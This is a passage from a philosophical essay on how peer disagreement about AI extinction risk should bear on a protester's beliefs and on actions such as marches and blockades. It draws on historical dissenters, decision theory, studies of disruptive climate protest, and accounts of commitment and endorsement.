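Even the Japanese example doesn't settle the matter as clearly as a winning bet would have, though Yudkowsky may well have been right that the old policy was too tight. The Bank of Japan aimed to raise inflation to 2% within about two years, but apart from a temporary jump after a tax increase in 2014, inflation stayed below that target until 2022.

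### Wegener and Duesberg

In 1912 Alfred Wegener, a German meteorologist, proposed that the continents had once been joined and had drifted apart. He pointed to matching coastlines, rocks and fossils on opposite sides of the Atlantic. Most geologists rejected the idea, especially in the United States. Physicists showed that the forces he suggested were far too weak to move continents, and he thought Greenland was moving metres a year when it moves only a few centimetres. He died in 1930, and geologists accepted the idea in the 1960s, after studies of the ocean floor. Naomi Oreskes argues in *The Rejection of Continental Drift* (1999) that American geologists had rejected the theory largely because it clashed with their ideas of how to do good science.

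Peter Duesberg, a molecular biologist at Berkeley, was a leading authority on retroviruses, the family that includes HIV. In 1987 he began to argue that HIV was harmless, and he later blamed AIDS on recreational drugs and on the medicines doctors used to treat it. A 1995 study of British haemophiliacs was a good test of his claims, because some had caught HIV from contaminated blood products and others had not. Among those with severe haemophilia, the death rate of the infected rose to about ten times that of the uninfected, but Duesberg did not change his mind.

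Wegener and Duesberg were both confident and had explanations for why their colleagues were wrong. Someone who trusted the better-qualified dissenter would have picked Duesberg, who was wrong but was writing about his own speciality, over Wegener, who was an outsider to geology.

Yudkowsky's test does better. A geologist in the 1920s could gain little by backing Wegener, whereas any scientist or drug company that found another cause of AIDS would have won fame and a fortune. But Duesberg argued that research money kept scientists committed to the HIV explanation, so the test works only for someone who can already tell a good account of the incentives from a bad one.

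On Kelly's early view, Wegener could stand firm to the extent that the fossils and rocks supported him. He turned out to be right, but that doesn't prove that this evidence already justified near-certainty. On the later view, Wegener, like the mathematician with the correct proof, should have been less sure than he was. Duesberg's position became much weaker on both views as the evidence came in.

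Science may still need people who stand firm, as Wegener did. Cocchiaro and Trpin argue in *The Puzzle of Scientific Disagreement* that conciliation suits quick disputes that no further evidence will settle, such as whether a distant car was a Jeep or a Land Rover. When more research is on the way, standing firm can stop a field from agreeing too early on a false answer. Two teams that disagree about the cause of a rare disease, for example, may do better to pursue separate lines of inquiry.

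This gives the protester a good reason to keep developing the case that AI will cause extinction, but a weaker reason to stay at 90%. A scientist can spend years on a hypothesis she thinks has a one in five chance of being true. If the protester stays near 90%, she should at least be able to name results that would lower her estimate, as the participants in the 2023 collaboration tried to do. She should also remember that Wegener is famous because he was right, and that people have forgotten most of the dissenters who were wrong.

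Duesberg is remembered partly because the South African government listened to him. President Thabo Mbeki appointed him to an advisory panel on AIDS in 2000, and the government delayed providing antiretroviral drugs. Pride Chigwedere and colleagues at Harvard estimated in 2008 that the delay caused more than 330,000 deaths.

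## From a probability to a decision to act

A person who can't tell whether a claim is true can suspend judgement about it, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that she has no such option when deciding whether to act. In its example, a doctor named Laksha has to choose between surgery and medication for a patient, and she and her colleagues all think it is a close call. She should suspend judgement about which treatment is better. But if she spends days looking into it, the patient goes without surgery for those days, just as if she had decided against it.

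If a protester is still undecided on the morning of a blockade and stays at home, the effect on the AI company is the same as if she had decided not to go. The same is true of a manager at the company who lets its research continue while he is undecided about extinction.

The encyclopedia suggests treating a dispute about an act as a dispute about a claim, such as "we should block this door". Whether that claim is true depends on more than the probability of extinction, so a researcher who puts that probability at 5% might support a blockade that a protester who puts it at 90% considers useless.

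### Acting on the credence that remains

The default position in this debate is that a person should act on the credence she has after giving other people's opinions their due weight. The diner who is no longer sure that each friend owes $43 shouldn't bet as if he were sure. Likewise, if the protester ought to lower her estimate from 90% to 41%, she should also plan as if the probability were 41%. She has accepted that the disagreement is evidence against her first estimate, and she would be ignoring that evidence if she went back to 90% when deciding what to do.

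The two numbers match Gregory Lewis's distinction between a person's own reading of the arguments and her all-things-considered view. Effective altruists often call the first an *independent impression*. It takes account of other people's reasons, but not of the fact that they hold their opinions. According to *Independent impression*, the idea was revived around 2017, when Katja Grace applied it in several posts. People can share their independent impressions in discussion, so that others don't count the same opinion twice, but make decisions using their all-things-considered views.

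Not everyone agrees with using the all-things-considered view for decisions. In the discussion beneath *Independent impressions*, a 2021 post by Michael Aird, one participant suggests that people should choose their research and careers by their own impressions, so that the community's work is spread across its members' opinions instead of all going to the most popular one. Another replies that it would be very inefficient for everyone to form a well-informed impression of every question relevant to their career, and more so as the community grows and its members specialise. Even if the suggestion is right about research, where a community can tolerate some projects that turn out to be pointless, it doesn't carry over easily to blockades, because every pointless blockade burdens outsiders.

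### The action threshold

An action threshold is the lowest credence at which an act's expected benefit exceeds its cost. Suppose that without the protest the risk of extinction is p, and that extinction would be a loss of V. The expected loss is then pV. Let q be the chance that the protest helps. If it does, it lowers the risk by a proportion g, from p to p(1 − g), which saves pgV. If it doesn't help, it backfires and raises the risk by a proportion h, to p(1 + h), which adds phV to the expected loss. With C for the cost of the protest to everyone affected:

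expected gain = p[qg − (1 − q)h]V − C

The protest is worth its cost if this is above zero. When the expression in square brackets is positive, the action threshold is:

p = C / ([qg − (1 − q)h]V)

When it is zero or negative, there is no threshold, and the protest isn't worth its cost at any value of p.

The numbers in this example are invented. If each of eight billion lives is valued at $10 million, somewhat below the figures American regulators use, V is $80 quadrillion. One blockade can't do much, so suppose it changes the risk by only one part in ten billion, with a 60% chance of lowering it and a 40% chance of raising it. The expected benefit is then $1.6 million multiplied by p, which is $80,000 for the researcher at 5% and $1.44 million for the protester at 90%.

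If the blockade costs $400,000 in lost working time, policing and legal fees, the action threshold is 25%, so the protester should think it worthwhile and the researcher should not. If a march costs $20,000, the threshold is 1.25%, and both should support it. An action costing $2 million would require a probability of 125%, so neither should support it. The protester's estimate of p is 18 times the researcher's, so the benefit is 18 times as large, but they should disagree only about actions that cost between $80,000 and $1.44 million.

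Conciliating may change her decision, depending on how many peers she includes. If she averages her estimate with that of one peer, it drops to 47.5% and the benefit to $760,000, which still justifies the blockade. If she averages it with those of nine peers, it drops to 13.5% and the benefit to $216,000, which doesn't.

### When a higher estimate counts against protesting

The table shows the blockade's expected gain, after subtracting the $400,000, for different chances that it helps.

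| Chance that the blockade helps | At an extinction estimate of 5% | At an extinction estimate of 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | −$320,000 | +$1,040,000 |
| 50% | −$400,000 | −$400,000 |
| 40% | −$480,000 | −$1,840,000 |

Whether the expression in the brackets is positive doesn't depend on p. If g and h are equal and the blockade is more likely to backfire than to help, it does more expected harm the more likely extinction is. At a 40% chance of helping, the protester therefore has more reason than the researcher to stay at home. Lowering the chance of helping from 60% to 40% also reduces her expected gain by $2.88 million, about twice as much as adopting the researcher's extinction estimate would.

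A blockade does more good than harm in expectation if its chance of success is above h / (g + h), where g is the good that success would do and h is the harm that failure would do. This threshold is about 9% if success would help ten times as much as failure would hurt, and 75% if failure would hurt three times as much as success would help.

The formula also assumes that g is the same for both people, which may favor the protester. Suppose her estimate is 90% because she thinks nobody knows how to control such systems and some company or government will build them whatever the public says. A blockade would then do very little, so she should use a smaller g than the researcher does. If her estimate is 90% because she thinks nobody is pressuring the companies, she can reasonably use a large g.

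Suppose a campaign halves the odds of extinction. For someone whose estimate is 5%, the probability falls to 2.6%, a drop of 2.4 percentage points. For someone at 90%, it falls to 81.8%, a drop of 8.2 points. That drop is a little over three times as large, although the initial estimate is 18 times as high. For someone at 99%, the probability falls only to 98.0%, a smaller drop than for the person at 5%. Near-certainty of extinction is therefore a poor reason to protest, because protesting could then barely reduce the probability.

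The protester thus also needs an opinion about whether blockades work, and other people will disagree with that too. The experts on this question are social scientists who study protest. An AI researcher has no special claim to know more about it than she does, and her own years of reading about AI don't help her either.

### Do disruptive protests change minds?

Most of the recent experiments on disruptive protest are about climate change. Joly, Wagner and Carstens (2025), in *Worth the Risk?*, asked 1,698 people in Germany to read one of three versions of an invented news report about a protest near the transport ministry in Berlin. In one version the activists gathered in a park, in another they blocked the street, and in the third they blocked the street and a driver responded with violence. Readers rated their support for the action on a scale from 1 to 11. The average was 8.0 for the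 park, 5.9 for the blockade and 5.6 for the blockade with violence. The three groups had about the same support for the activists' demands, feelings towards other climate groups and willingness to vote for each of the main parties.

The participants were volunteers, two thirds of them men, and leaned further left than Germans in general, although the pattern was much the same in the underrepresented subgroups. A bigger worry is that 23% of those who read about the park remembered a blocked street. They apparently already thought of climate activists as people who block roads, so reading one more report of a roadblock may have had little effect on their views.

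Other German research has similar findings. *How Confrontational Protest Shapes Public Opinion* (Saldivia Gonzatti, Schürmann and colleagues, 2026) reports two surveys and two experiments. Peaceful demonstrations increased sympathy for the movement. Blockades and attacks on artworks reduced it, mostly among left-leaning people, because right-leaning people had little sympathy to begin with. Neither kind of protest changed support for climate policy. *Disruptive Activism and Environmental Policy Support* (Streyczek, 2025) used the dates and locations of real protests by the group Last Generation to isolate their effect on survey answers. It found no direct effect on environmental attitudes or support for the Green Party.

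An argument from Roger Hallam, a co-founder of Extinction Rebellion and Just Stop Oil, makes these results sound like good news. *Explaining the joke* summarises it as saying that when people support the cause but can't stand the methods, they have approved of the only thing that matters. One reply is that they may have approved of the cause before the protest, perhaps more strongly. The German experiments suggest that the protest usually doesn't change this approval, which is reassuring about backlash but also means that a blockade doesn't win people over.

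### Attention, and what people do with it

Disruption is better at getting attention. Vandeweerdt's *Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects* reports preliminary results from a randomised trial in Britain. The researchers collected every mainstream news article about a disruptive environmental protest over two years and drew a random sample of 100, weighted towards the widely read ones. They showed one article each to 2,573 people and compared them with 649 who read none.

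Among people who read no article, 13% named the environment as one of the country's top problems, and reading one raised this by 13%. Average support for three environmental policies rose by 3% from 47%, and the share of people who saw themselves as environmentalists fell by 5% from 54%. These changes are probably in percentage points, because a relative rise of 13% from 13% would be too small to detect with so few people. Concern about climate change didn't measurably shift. When the researchers asked twelve colleagues whether the gain in policy support mattered more than the fall in environmentalist identity, six leaned towards yes, one leaned towards no and five couldn't say. So people who study protest disagree about whether the same results are good or bad for a movement.

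Vandeweerdt's earlier work found a backlash against activists' own demands. The University of Copenhagen's *The Paradox of Climate Protest* (2025) reports that people who read about either a motorway blockade in Denmark or an interrupted snooker match in Britain were then 10 to 19 percent more likely to name climate change as a major issue, but less supportive of what the protesters wanted. Those who read about activists blocking a road to oppose new motorways became more supportive of new motorways. Vandeweerdt considers the gain in attention much larger than the backlash. Anthropocene's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) reports a similar finding by an Australian researcher, that extreme protests risked antipathy towards the group responsible but could increase concern about climate change.

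If AI protests work like this, a blockade outside Anthropic might make people more worried about AI but less willing to accept a permanent ban on artificial general intelligence. A campaigner who wants AI higher on the political agenda could reasonably accept that result, but it would be a bad one for Stop AI, which demands the ban.

Attention also does little good if people don't learn what the protesters want. *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil's civil disobedience* (Berglund, Davis and Finnerty, 2026) examines three years of the British group's campaign, whose central demand was an end to new oil and gas licences. In a July 2023 survey of 250 people, 83% had heard of the group, but only 17 people (7%) could describe the demand with reasonable accuracy. Newspapers wrote far more about the group than about Greenpeace, but they focused mostly on disorder and crime.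 In samples of 60 articles, the share that quoted the activists fell by about half between April 2022 and June 2023.

Still, coverage of oil and gas licences tended to rise with coverage of Just Stop Oil, and both main parties took public positions on the issue. Berglund and colleagues found no sign that the group had changed public opinion on climate change or the licences, and judged it neither effective nor counterproductive in that respect. They are less sure about its effect on the law, because politicians used the group to justify tougher penalties for protest. Only 29% of the people they surveyed favoured prison for nonviolent disruptive protest in general, but in another poll a majority welcomed the long sentences given to Just Stop Oil's members.

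A group that most people dislike might also make its moderate allies look more reasonable. Social scientists call this the radical flank effect, and here it would mean that Stop AI's blockades increase support for PauseAI. Berglund and colleagues report that experiments support the effect, but surveys around real events support it only very slightly. Joly and colleagues found no effect on allied groups.

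### From public opinion to a company's decisions

A protest could change what a company or government does without changing public opinion, but the evidence on such effects is weaker. Animal Charity Evaluators' *Better for Animals* reviews research on protests for animals and finds too little of it to say that they reliably help to win new laws or corporate concessions. Grist describes a more encouraging review of 50 recent studies by Yale researchers. It found that climate protests tended to move media coverage and public opinion towards the cause and did not appear to backfire, even when they were disruptive. *Do protests work?* gives a 90% credence that protests work in certain contexts, but says it is unclear how far this generalises.

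Protests against AI have produced little evidence about whether such protests work. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026) catalogues campaigns against AI systems and their outcomes. In October 2024, under heavy public pressure, a local council removed data centres from its list of permitted land uses, which ended a planned project. The 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments prompted discussion of regulation and safety audits but didn't lead to a pause. The catalogue also lists Reichstadter's hunger strike outside Anthropic. The council could stop the project by changing its own rules, but nobody outside an AI company can stop its research so easily.

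A fast may do better than a blockade. Joly and colleagues cite a laboratory study in which people read news stories about rebel groups. People viewed a group more favourably when the story mentioned hunger strikes or demonstrations than when they knew nothing of its tactics, while stories about blockades and sit-ins made no significant difference. The study tested opinions of armed movements, so it is only weak evidence about Callender's fast.

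Together, the studies suggest that a blockade gets attention, makes the protesters less popular and has little effect on what people want governments to do. Both g and h are therefore probably small, at least where they depend on public opinion, and the evidence doesn't support a confident claim that blockades work or that they backfire. A protester relying on this evidence is not close to the 60% in the example. She also faces disagreement from her peers, since many people who share her fear of extinction think that blockades hurt the cause.

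### Confidence that an act will succeed

Some philosophers think that disagreement can make an act irrational by reducing a person's confidence that it will work. On this view, someone acts rationally towards a goal only if she is confident enough that the conditions for success hold. How confident she must be depends on the stakes, the urgency and her alternatives.

Suppose a surgeon is 95% confident of a diagnosis and can rationally operate only if she is at least 80% confident. An equally good colleague, looking at the same scans, is 35% confident. If she gives his opinion equal weight, she drops to 65% and should not operate yet. A strong steadfast view would let her keep her 95% and operate, which seems reckless and so counts against the view. A defender of the view could reply that disagreement restricts what she does more than what she believes, so she should keep her 95% but owes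 the patient another test before she operates.

The protester's success conditions differ from the surgeon's. Her goal is to prevent extinction, so she needs confidence that the blockade will help, and a high extinction estimate doesn't give her that confidence. If she is 70% confident that blockades help and an experienced campaigner she respects is 30% confident, averaging the two estimates gives 50%. With g equal to h, the expected benefit is then zero, even if everyone agrees that extinction is 90% likely.

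It is hard to say how confident she has to be, though. People rationally try things that will probably fail, such as an experimental drug when nothing else is left. Requiring 80% confidence would rule out nearly every protest in history. Her confidence also depends on how she describes the goal. She can be almost certain that blocking a lobby will get into the newspapers but have very little confidence that it will lead to a treaty. The argument is more convincing as a warning to check that the act serves the goal she cares about than as a case for a fixed minimum for q.

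### Deciding with a range of probabilities

The protester has seen answers from 5% to 90% and may feel that no single number represents her opinion. Some decision theorists allow a person to have a set of probabilities instead, in this case every value from 5% to 90%. She then needs a rule for choosing among acts that look good on some of those probabilities and bad on others.

Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed the best-known rule, *maximin expected utility*, in 1989. For each option, she finds the probability in her set that makes its expected value lowest, and then chooses the option whose lowest value is highest. Staying at home and joining the blockade both have their lowest expected value at a 90% extinction risk, because extinction is terrible either way. At 90% the $400,000 blockade comes out $1.04 million ahead, so under this rule she joins it, in effect acting as if the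 highest estimate in the range were correct. The blockade loses $320,000 at 5%, but this doesn't change her choice because 5% isn't the worst case for either option.

Maximin favours the blockade when she is unsure only about the danger, but the result reverses if she is also unsure whether blockades work. Suppose the chance that this one helps is anywhere from 40% to 60%. The worst case for the blockade is now an extinction risk of 90% and a 40% chance of helping, which leaves her $1.84 million worse off than if she had stayed at home, so maximin favours not going.

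One complaint about maximin is that it gives a far-fetched estimate at the edge of the range as much influence as a well-supported one near the middle. Brian Hill's *Confidence and Decision* (2013) answers this with a model in which a person has several ranges, one inside another, and is more confident in the wider ones. The higher the stakes of a decision, the wider the range she should use. The protester might lean towards saying that a protest has a 55% to 60% chance of helping, but feel confident only that the chance is between 40% and 75%. When deciding whether to hand out leaflets, she can use the narrow range. Even 55% is above the break-even point of 50%, so she should hand them out if it takes little enough time and effort. When deciding whether to chain a door shut, she should use the wide range, whose lower end is below 50% and so counts against doing it.

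This fits the common opinion that people need firmer grounds for drastic acts than for mild ones, but only if "stakes" means how much the particular act could gain or lose. If she counts the possible extinction of humanity, the stakes are enormous for handing out leaflets too, and the rule no longer separates drastic acts from mild ones.

In *Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, Adam Elga doubts that any rule for ranges is acceptable. He accepts that several credences may be permissible on the same evidence, but insists that each must be a precise number, and challenges anyone who disagrees to say how imprecise credences should guide action. His example uses two bets on the same claim. The first loses $10 if the claim is true and wins $15 if it is false, and the second wins $15 if it is true and loses $10 if it is false. Anyone who takes both is sure to gain $5. But someone whose probability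 for the claim runs from 5% to 90%, and who applies maximin to each bet as it is offered, will turn down both, because the first has an expected loss of $7.50 at 90% and the second has an expected loss of $8.75 at 5%.

Defenders of ranges can say that she should consider the two bets together, and under maximin she would then take both. That works if she knows the second bet is coming, but a protester seldom knows which opportunities she will get next. As in the example, she could turn down a series of reasonable actions one at a time, each because of a different worst case.

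### Are the estimates too unreliable to use?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue that nobody should base policy on numbers like these. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they consider three ways of arriving at a probability. The first is to count similar past cases, as insurers do with car accidents, but no past case is similar enough to extinction from AI. The second is to calculate it from a well-tested theory, as astronomers can for an asteroid on a known path, but there is no such theory of AI. The third is personal judgement, which they regard as a guess that looks more precise than it is. Skill at ordinary forecasting doesn't show skill at this, because nobody can check enough forecasts of rare disasters to tell a good forecaster from a bad one.

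Survey evidence supports them. In one survey, the public's extinction estimates fell sharply when people answered in odds instead of percentages. An estimate that changes so much with the wording of a question is a poor basis for a calculation.

But the objection applies to low estimates as much as to high ones. If 90% is a guess, so are 5% and 0.1%, and a company that continues its research because it considers the risk small is relying on a guess. Laksha can't use poor evidence as a reason to refuse to treat her patient, and a government that doesn't decide whether to regulate AI leaves it unregulated. Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that governments should prefer policies that make sense whatever the probability, and should justify burdensome restrictions with reasons that people can examine.

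Some decisions need only a rough probability. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, modelled how much an imaginary planner, acting on behalf of all humanity, should pay to reduce the risk of catastrophe from AI. They found that a large investment in safety research is worthwhile even if the probability is low, and that the planner may prefer not to develop the most capable AI if nobody can remove the risk. Someone who accepts this can conclude that the world spends too little on safety without choosing between 5% and 90%. But a protester deciding whether to block a door can learn very little about the effects of a blockade from an argument about how much humanity should spend on research.

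Unreliable estimates therefore most weaken the case for acts that are justified only if the estimate is high. Any estimate above 1.25% justifies the $20,000 march, but the $400,000 blockade requires at least 25%. A protester who can't defend an estimate that high can't justify the blockade this way.

### Tiny probabilities and vast stakes

Another worry is that the calculation valued the blockade at up to $1.44 million even though it changed the risk by only one part in ten billion. If V also includes everyone who might live in the future, it could be thousands or millions of times larger, and almost any act with the slightest chance of helping would seem worth almost any sacrifice. Philosophers call this kind of reasoning *fanaticism*. In a well-known example, Pascal's mugging, a stranger promises an astronomical reward for the contents of someone's wallet. If the promised reward is large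 enough, handing over the wallet seems worthwhile however unlikely he is to pay.

The probability that matters for the decision is the chance that this particular act prevents extinction. In the example, that is 5% times 60% times one in ten billion, or three in a trillion. Protesters often reply that 5% isn't a tiny probability, and they are right about the chance of extinction. But even if that chance were 90%, the chance that the act prevents extinction would be only 54 in a trillion.

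An act can be reasonable even if it has only a small chance of making a difference. Andrew Gelman, Nate Silver and Aaron Edlin estimated that an average American's vote had about a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding the 2008 presidential election, and few people think it was foolish to vote. One way to avoid Pascal's mugging is to treat probabilities below some cut-off as zero, but if each voter's chance is below the cut-off, this implies that each should consider voting pointless, even though together they decide the election. Hayden Wilkinson argues in *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022) that rejecting fanaticism leads to consequences at least as strange as accepting it.

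We can reach a practical answer without settling that dispute. Vast stakes multiply the harm a protest might do as well as the good. Suppose V is a thousand times larger than in the example. At an extinction estimate of 5%, a blockade with a 60% chance of helping then has an expected benefit of $80 million, while one with a 40% chance has an expected harm of $80 million. With stakes that large, even the difference between 50.1% and 49.9% can outweigh any ordinary cost, and no study of protest can measure q that precisely. The argument therefore can't justify just any act, because for most acts nobody can tell whether the expected effect is good or bad.

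The same reasoning can also favour building AI. In Growiec and Prettner's model, a planner accepts a large risk of extinction in exchange for faster growth only if there is no limit to how good life can become, because the benefits of a very rich future can then outweigh that risk. A protester who relies on unlimited stakes therefore has to explain why the dangers of AI count but the potential benefits don't.

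She would do better to consider the movement as a whole. Suppose it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of bringing about a treaty that would halve the risk. At an extinction estimate of 5%, the chance that the movement prevents extinction is about 1 in 40,000. Governments routinely regulate dangers of about that size, so the argument doesn't depend on probabilities measured in trillionths. But she must also count the whole movement's downsides, including the blockades that achieve nothing and any laws against protest that they help bring about.

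## Arguments that disagreement binds action less than belief

In these examples, the protester has acted on the credence she had left after giving other people's opinions their due weight. Several philosophers think a person can accept that disagreement lowers her credence and still carry on, in some respects, as before. If they are right, a protester whose credence has dropped from 90% to 41% might not have to change her plans as much as that drop suggests. She might publish an argument that AI will cause extinction, join a legal march or blockade an office, and the philosophers' arguments may apply to some of these acts but not others, because most of them were writing about religion, ethics or academic research.

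### Staying committed after losing confidence

Buchak argues in *A Faithful Response to Disagreement* that disagreement should lower a person's credence but need not end her belief. What a person should believe now can depend partly on commitments she had good reason to make earlier. Buchak's argument responds to the worry that conciliation leaves people without convictions.

Buchak borrows a model from the philosopher Isaac Levi that treats belief as a gamble. Let X be the claim that AI will cause human extinction. A person can believe X, believe that X is false, or stay agnostic, with these payoffs:

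| | X is true | X is false |
|---|---|---|
| Believe X | 1 | 0 |
| Stay agnostic | M | M |
| Believe that X is false | 0 | 1 |

Being agnostic about X has a payoff of M, which is at least 0.5 and less than 1, and is higher for people who care more about avoiding error. Believing X has an expected payoff equal to a person's credence in X, so she should believe it only if her credence is above M. If M is 0.75, a protester whose credence in extinction is 90% should believe that it is coming. If her credence falls to 50%, she should become agnostic.

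In this basic model, she gains nothing by promising herself to go on believing X whatever she hears. If she gives up the belief because of contrary evidence, she gains M, or 0.75, if it was false and loses only 1 − M, or 0.25, if it was true. Whenever the evidence leaves her credence at or below M, reconsidering is at least as good as keeping the belief.

Buchak therefore adds a benefit, b, which a person receives only if she stays committed to X and X is true. This benefit might arise because people value believing steadily in a friend's honesty more than believing in it on and off, or because someone who takes a claim as settled can build on it without starting again each time. It might also arise because long projects need persistence, and Buchak's examples include life in a convent and work against poverty. A campaign against AI also needs persistence, because a member who drops out whenever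 she meets a persuasive sceptic will probably achieve little.

With this benefit, continuing to believe X has an expected payoff of p(1 + b). She should keep her commitment if this is greater than M, which means:

p > M / (1 + b)

In one of Buchak's examples, M is 0.75 and b is 0.6, so the threshold is about 0.47. A person's confidence in a belief drops from 90% to 50%. Keeping the belief is then worth 0.8, and becoming agnostic is worth 0.75. She should keep the belief, although she would have no good reason to adopt it if she were considering the question for the first time.

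If the protester averages her 90% with one researcher's 5%, she ends up at 47.5%. Her commitment is then worth 0.475 × 1.6, or 0.76, so she barely passes. If she averages log-odds instead, she ends up at 41%, and her commitment is worth only about 0.65, so she fails. Whether she may keep the belief would then depend on a technical choice of averaging method.

If she is one of ten people and their estimates are simply averaged, her credence in extinction falls to 13.5% and her commitment is worth about 0.22. To do better than agnosticism, she would need a b above about 4.6. That threshold is too low, because at 13.5% she could instead believe that extinction won't happen, which has an expected payoff of 0.865 and raises the required b to more than 5.4. Buchak's argument is meant for people whose remaining credence is middling, and Buchak says that someone who meets many independent dissenters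 and no supporters should rethink her commitment.

Even 0.6 is a large value for b, the benefit of commitment. Buchak suggests comparing b with the advantage of a true belief over agnosticism, which is 0.25 here, so b has to be more than twice that advantage. Buchak admits in a footnote that such a value is very high, and that for many starting credences it would make committing to X and committing to its opposite both better than agnosticism. A smaller benefit is enough if giving up the commitment carries a penalty, for example after a public vow. With b at 0.2 and a penalty of 0.2 for backing out, the threshold is about 0.46. But the penalty also makes it harder for a protester to correct a mistake.

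The researcher can use the same argument. If he averages too, he also ends up at 47.5%, so he is 52.5% confident that extinction won't happen. With the same M and b, his commitment is worth 0.84, so he may keep his belief by a wider margin than she may keep hers. Buchak accepts that two people can share a credence and rationally hold opposite beliefs. A protester who relies on this has to grant that a manager at the AI company may be just as rational in believing that the work is safe.

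It may also matter when the protester learned of the disagreement. The person in Buchak's example starts out thinking there is only a 10% chance of meeting contrary evidence. The protester may have known all along that most experts would disagree with her. If so, she should never have been at 90% after taking everything into account. Buchak answers that the protester can judge the arguments first, commit herself on that basis, and only then consider what other people think. This reasonably describes how people form convictions, but she would still have had grounds to doubt her commitment from the start.

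### From beliefs to acts

That model concerns belief, but *Faith and steadfastness in the face of counter-evidence* (Buchak 2017) makes a parallel argument about action. In its example, Mary is choosing a business partner. Andy would be worth 9 to her if honest and −1 if a fraud, and Bob would be worth 7 either way. She is 90% confident that Andy is honest, but investigators are about to publish a report on him. If they find him guilty, her confidence will fall to 83%.

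Mary dislikes risk, so she gives extra weight to the worse outcomes. On Buchak's figures, committing to Andy whatever the report's verdict is worth 7.1 to her now, waiting for the report is worth 7.05, and choosing Bob is worth 7. She would prefer Bob after a guilty verdict, but she should still commit to Andy today and keep to it, because a mistaken report could lead her to give up a good partnership.

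The benefit b plays no part in this example. Commitment helps Mary because she is averse to risk, and in other versions because waiting would leave her worse off. Someone who simply maximised expected payoff would not need to commit, since Andy's expected payoff is still about 7.3 at 83%. The evidence against Andy is also weak, and the fall from 90% to 83% is much smaller than the protester's fall to 47.5% or 13.5%. Buchak thinks Mary should abandon Andy if she finds conclusive proof of fraud.

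We can still add a bonus for persistence to the invented blockade, which had an expected benefit of $1.6 million multiplied by p and cost $400,000. If belonging to a steady campaign makes each action more effective by a proportion b, the action threshold becomes:

p = 400,000 / (1,600,000 × (1 + b))

Without the bonus for persistence, the blockade's threshold is 25%. For a protester who puts the probability of extinction at 13.5%, persistence would have to make the blockade at least 85% more effective. She needs a much smaller bonus to justify the blockade than to keep her belief, because she can justify the blockade without being confident of extinction. The $20,000 march has a threshold of 1.25%, so it needs no bonus.

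But this calculation doesn't show that disagreement matters less for action, because it also depends on an estimate of how much persistence achieves, which her peers may dispute too. If blockades tend to backfire, a more persistent campaign does more harm.

She also has to be careful how she uses a belief she has kept out of commitment. If she plans as though extinction were certain, she will value the blockade at $1.6 million, although at a probability of 13.5% it isn't worth its cost. Mary bears the loss if Andy is a fraud, and Buchak describes faith in general as a willingness to take such risks oneself. A protester who gives up her evenings for a cause that may be mistaken is in Mary's position, but when she blocks a door, she also imposes the risk on the people who can't get in.

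Dormandy, in *Evidence-Seeking as an Expression of Faith*, rejects Buchak's further claim that faith requires a person to forgo evidence that might affect her decision. Dormandy's counterexample comes from the Book of Job, where looking for evidence before deciding whether to worship God can express great faith. Similarly, a protester can be wholly committed to preventing extinction and still want to find out whether blockades help. If blockades don't help, her commitment gives her a reason to do something else.

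### Thinking for oneself and placing bets

Everett (2015), in *Peer Disagreement and Two Principles of Rational Belief*, compares two long-running contests. He and his brother compete to work out square roots in their heads, with 30 seconds for each. They win about equally often, and when their answers differ, Everett suspends judgement. He has also argued about philosophy for decades with a friend from graduate school who seems to be just as good at it, but when they disagree, he keeps his own view.

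Everett thinks both responses are rational because they follow different principles. According to the principle of *probability*, a person should believe whatever is most likely on all her evidence, including other people's opinions. According to the principle of *autonomy*, she should rely on her own judgement of the arguments and the objective evidence. She should still consider her friend's reasons on their merits, but give no weight to the mere fact that he disagrees.

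Autonomy is valuable because people want to understand the world as well as to guess correctly, and because hard problems need many thinkers working independently. Everett adds that it is difficult to develop an unpopular theory for years without believing it. Galileo, for example, couldn't bring himself to treat the Earth's motion as a mere hypothesis, as Church officials encouraged him to do. When the two principles conflict, Everett says, a person can believe in two ways at once, with a view about how she would bet and an opinion she is prepared to defend.

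The protester could therefore hold the opinion that extinction is 90% likely while betting at 47.5% or 13.5%. Everett assigns probability to "individuals who need to act", so the protester should still consider the experts' views when she acts, just as someone who has to bet her life on a disputed fact should count her peers' testimony. Doctors, similarly, are expected to follow the standards of care their profession has agreed on, even if they have interesting theories of their own.

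On this account, disagreement constrains the protester less when she argues than when she acts. She may rely on her own estimate in an essay about extinction, but she should use the lower estimate when deciding whether to join a blockade. A march is partly an expression of opinion and partly an attempt to change policy. She can join one using either estimate, because marching is justified if the chance of extinction is at least 1.25%.

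Activists probably need conviction psychologically as much as Galileo did, since they too face ridicule and sometimes arrest. But Everett defends conviction because it helps people develop and test ideas. It doesn't follow that a person should rely on an untested idea when other people will suffer if it is wrong.

### Championing a view without believing it

Other philosophers would let the protester drop the belief and keep arguing. Fleisher's *A Defense of Endorsement* says that a researcher who *endorses* a theory defends it, uses it as a premise and plans her work around it, and that she can do so even if she thinks it is probably false. Besides evidence, she may have what Fleisher calls inquisitive reasons, which are good reasons to pursue a theory but don't make it more likely to be true. For example, the theory may be easy to test, or nobody else may be working on it.

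Fleisher's example is Barry Marshall and Robin Warren, who argued that bacteria cause stomach ulcers when most doctors were sure they didn't. The two risked their reputations on an idea that the evidence at the time seemed to count against. Fleisher thinks this was reasonable because they could endorse the idea as worth investigating even if it was unlikely. He thinks belief can't explain why it was reasonable, because belief should respond only to evidence.

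For similar reasons, an AI researcher might endorse the claim that current training methods lead to extinction. The claim gives her a research programme and prompts people to look for flaws in the argument. She can publish it even if her credence in it is 13.5% or lower. But Fleisher limits endorsement to inquiry, and says people do better to follow their beliefs and credences when they place bets, build things or advise on public policy. A march for a ban and a blockade in support of one are both attempts to influence policy, so endorsement can't justify either. The march is still reasonable on her credence alone.

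Jackson, who separated belief from credence in the argument described earlier, objects that endorsement is spineless. A philosopher might defend a theory at a conference and then admit over drinks that she is only 40% confident in it. Fleisher replies that standing by an improbable theory takes courage, and that admitting its improbability is proper humility. A protester should decide whether to join a blockade based on the confidence she would admit to in private, even if she defends a stronger view in public.

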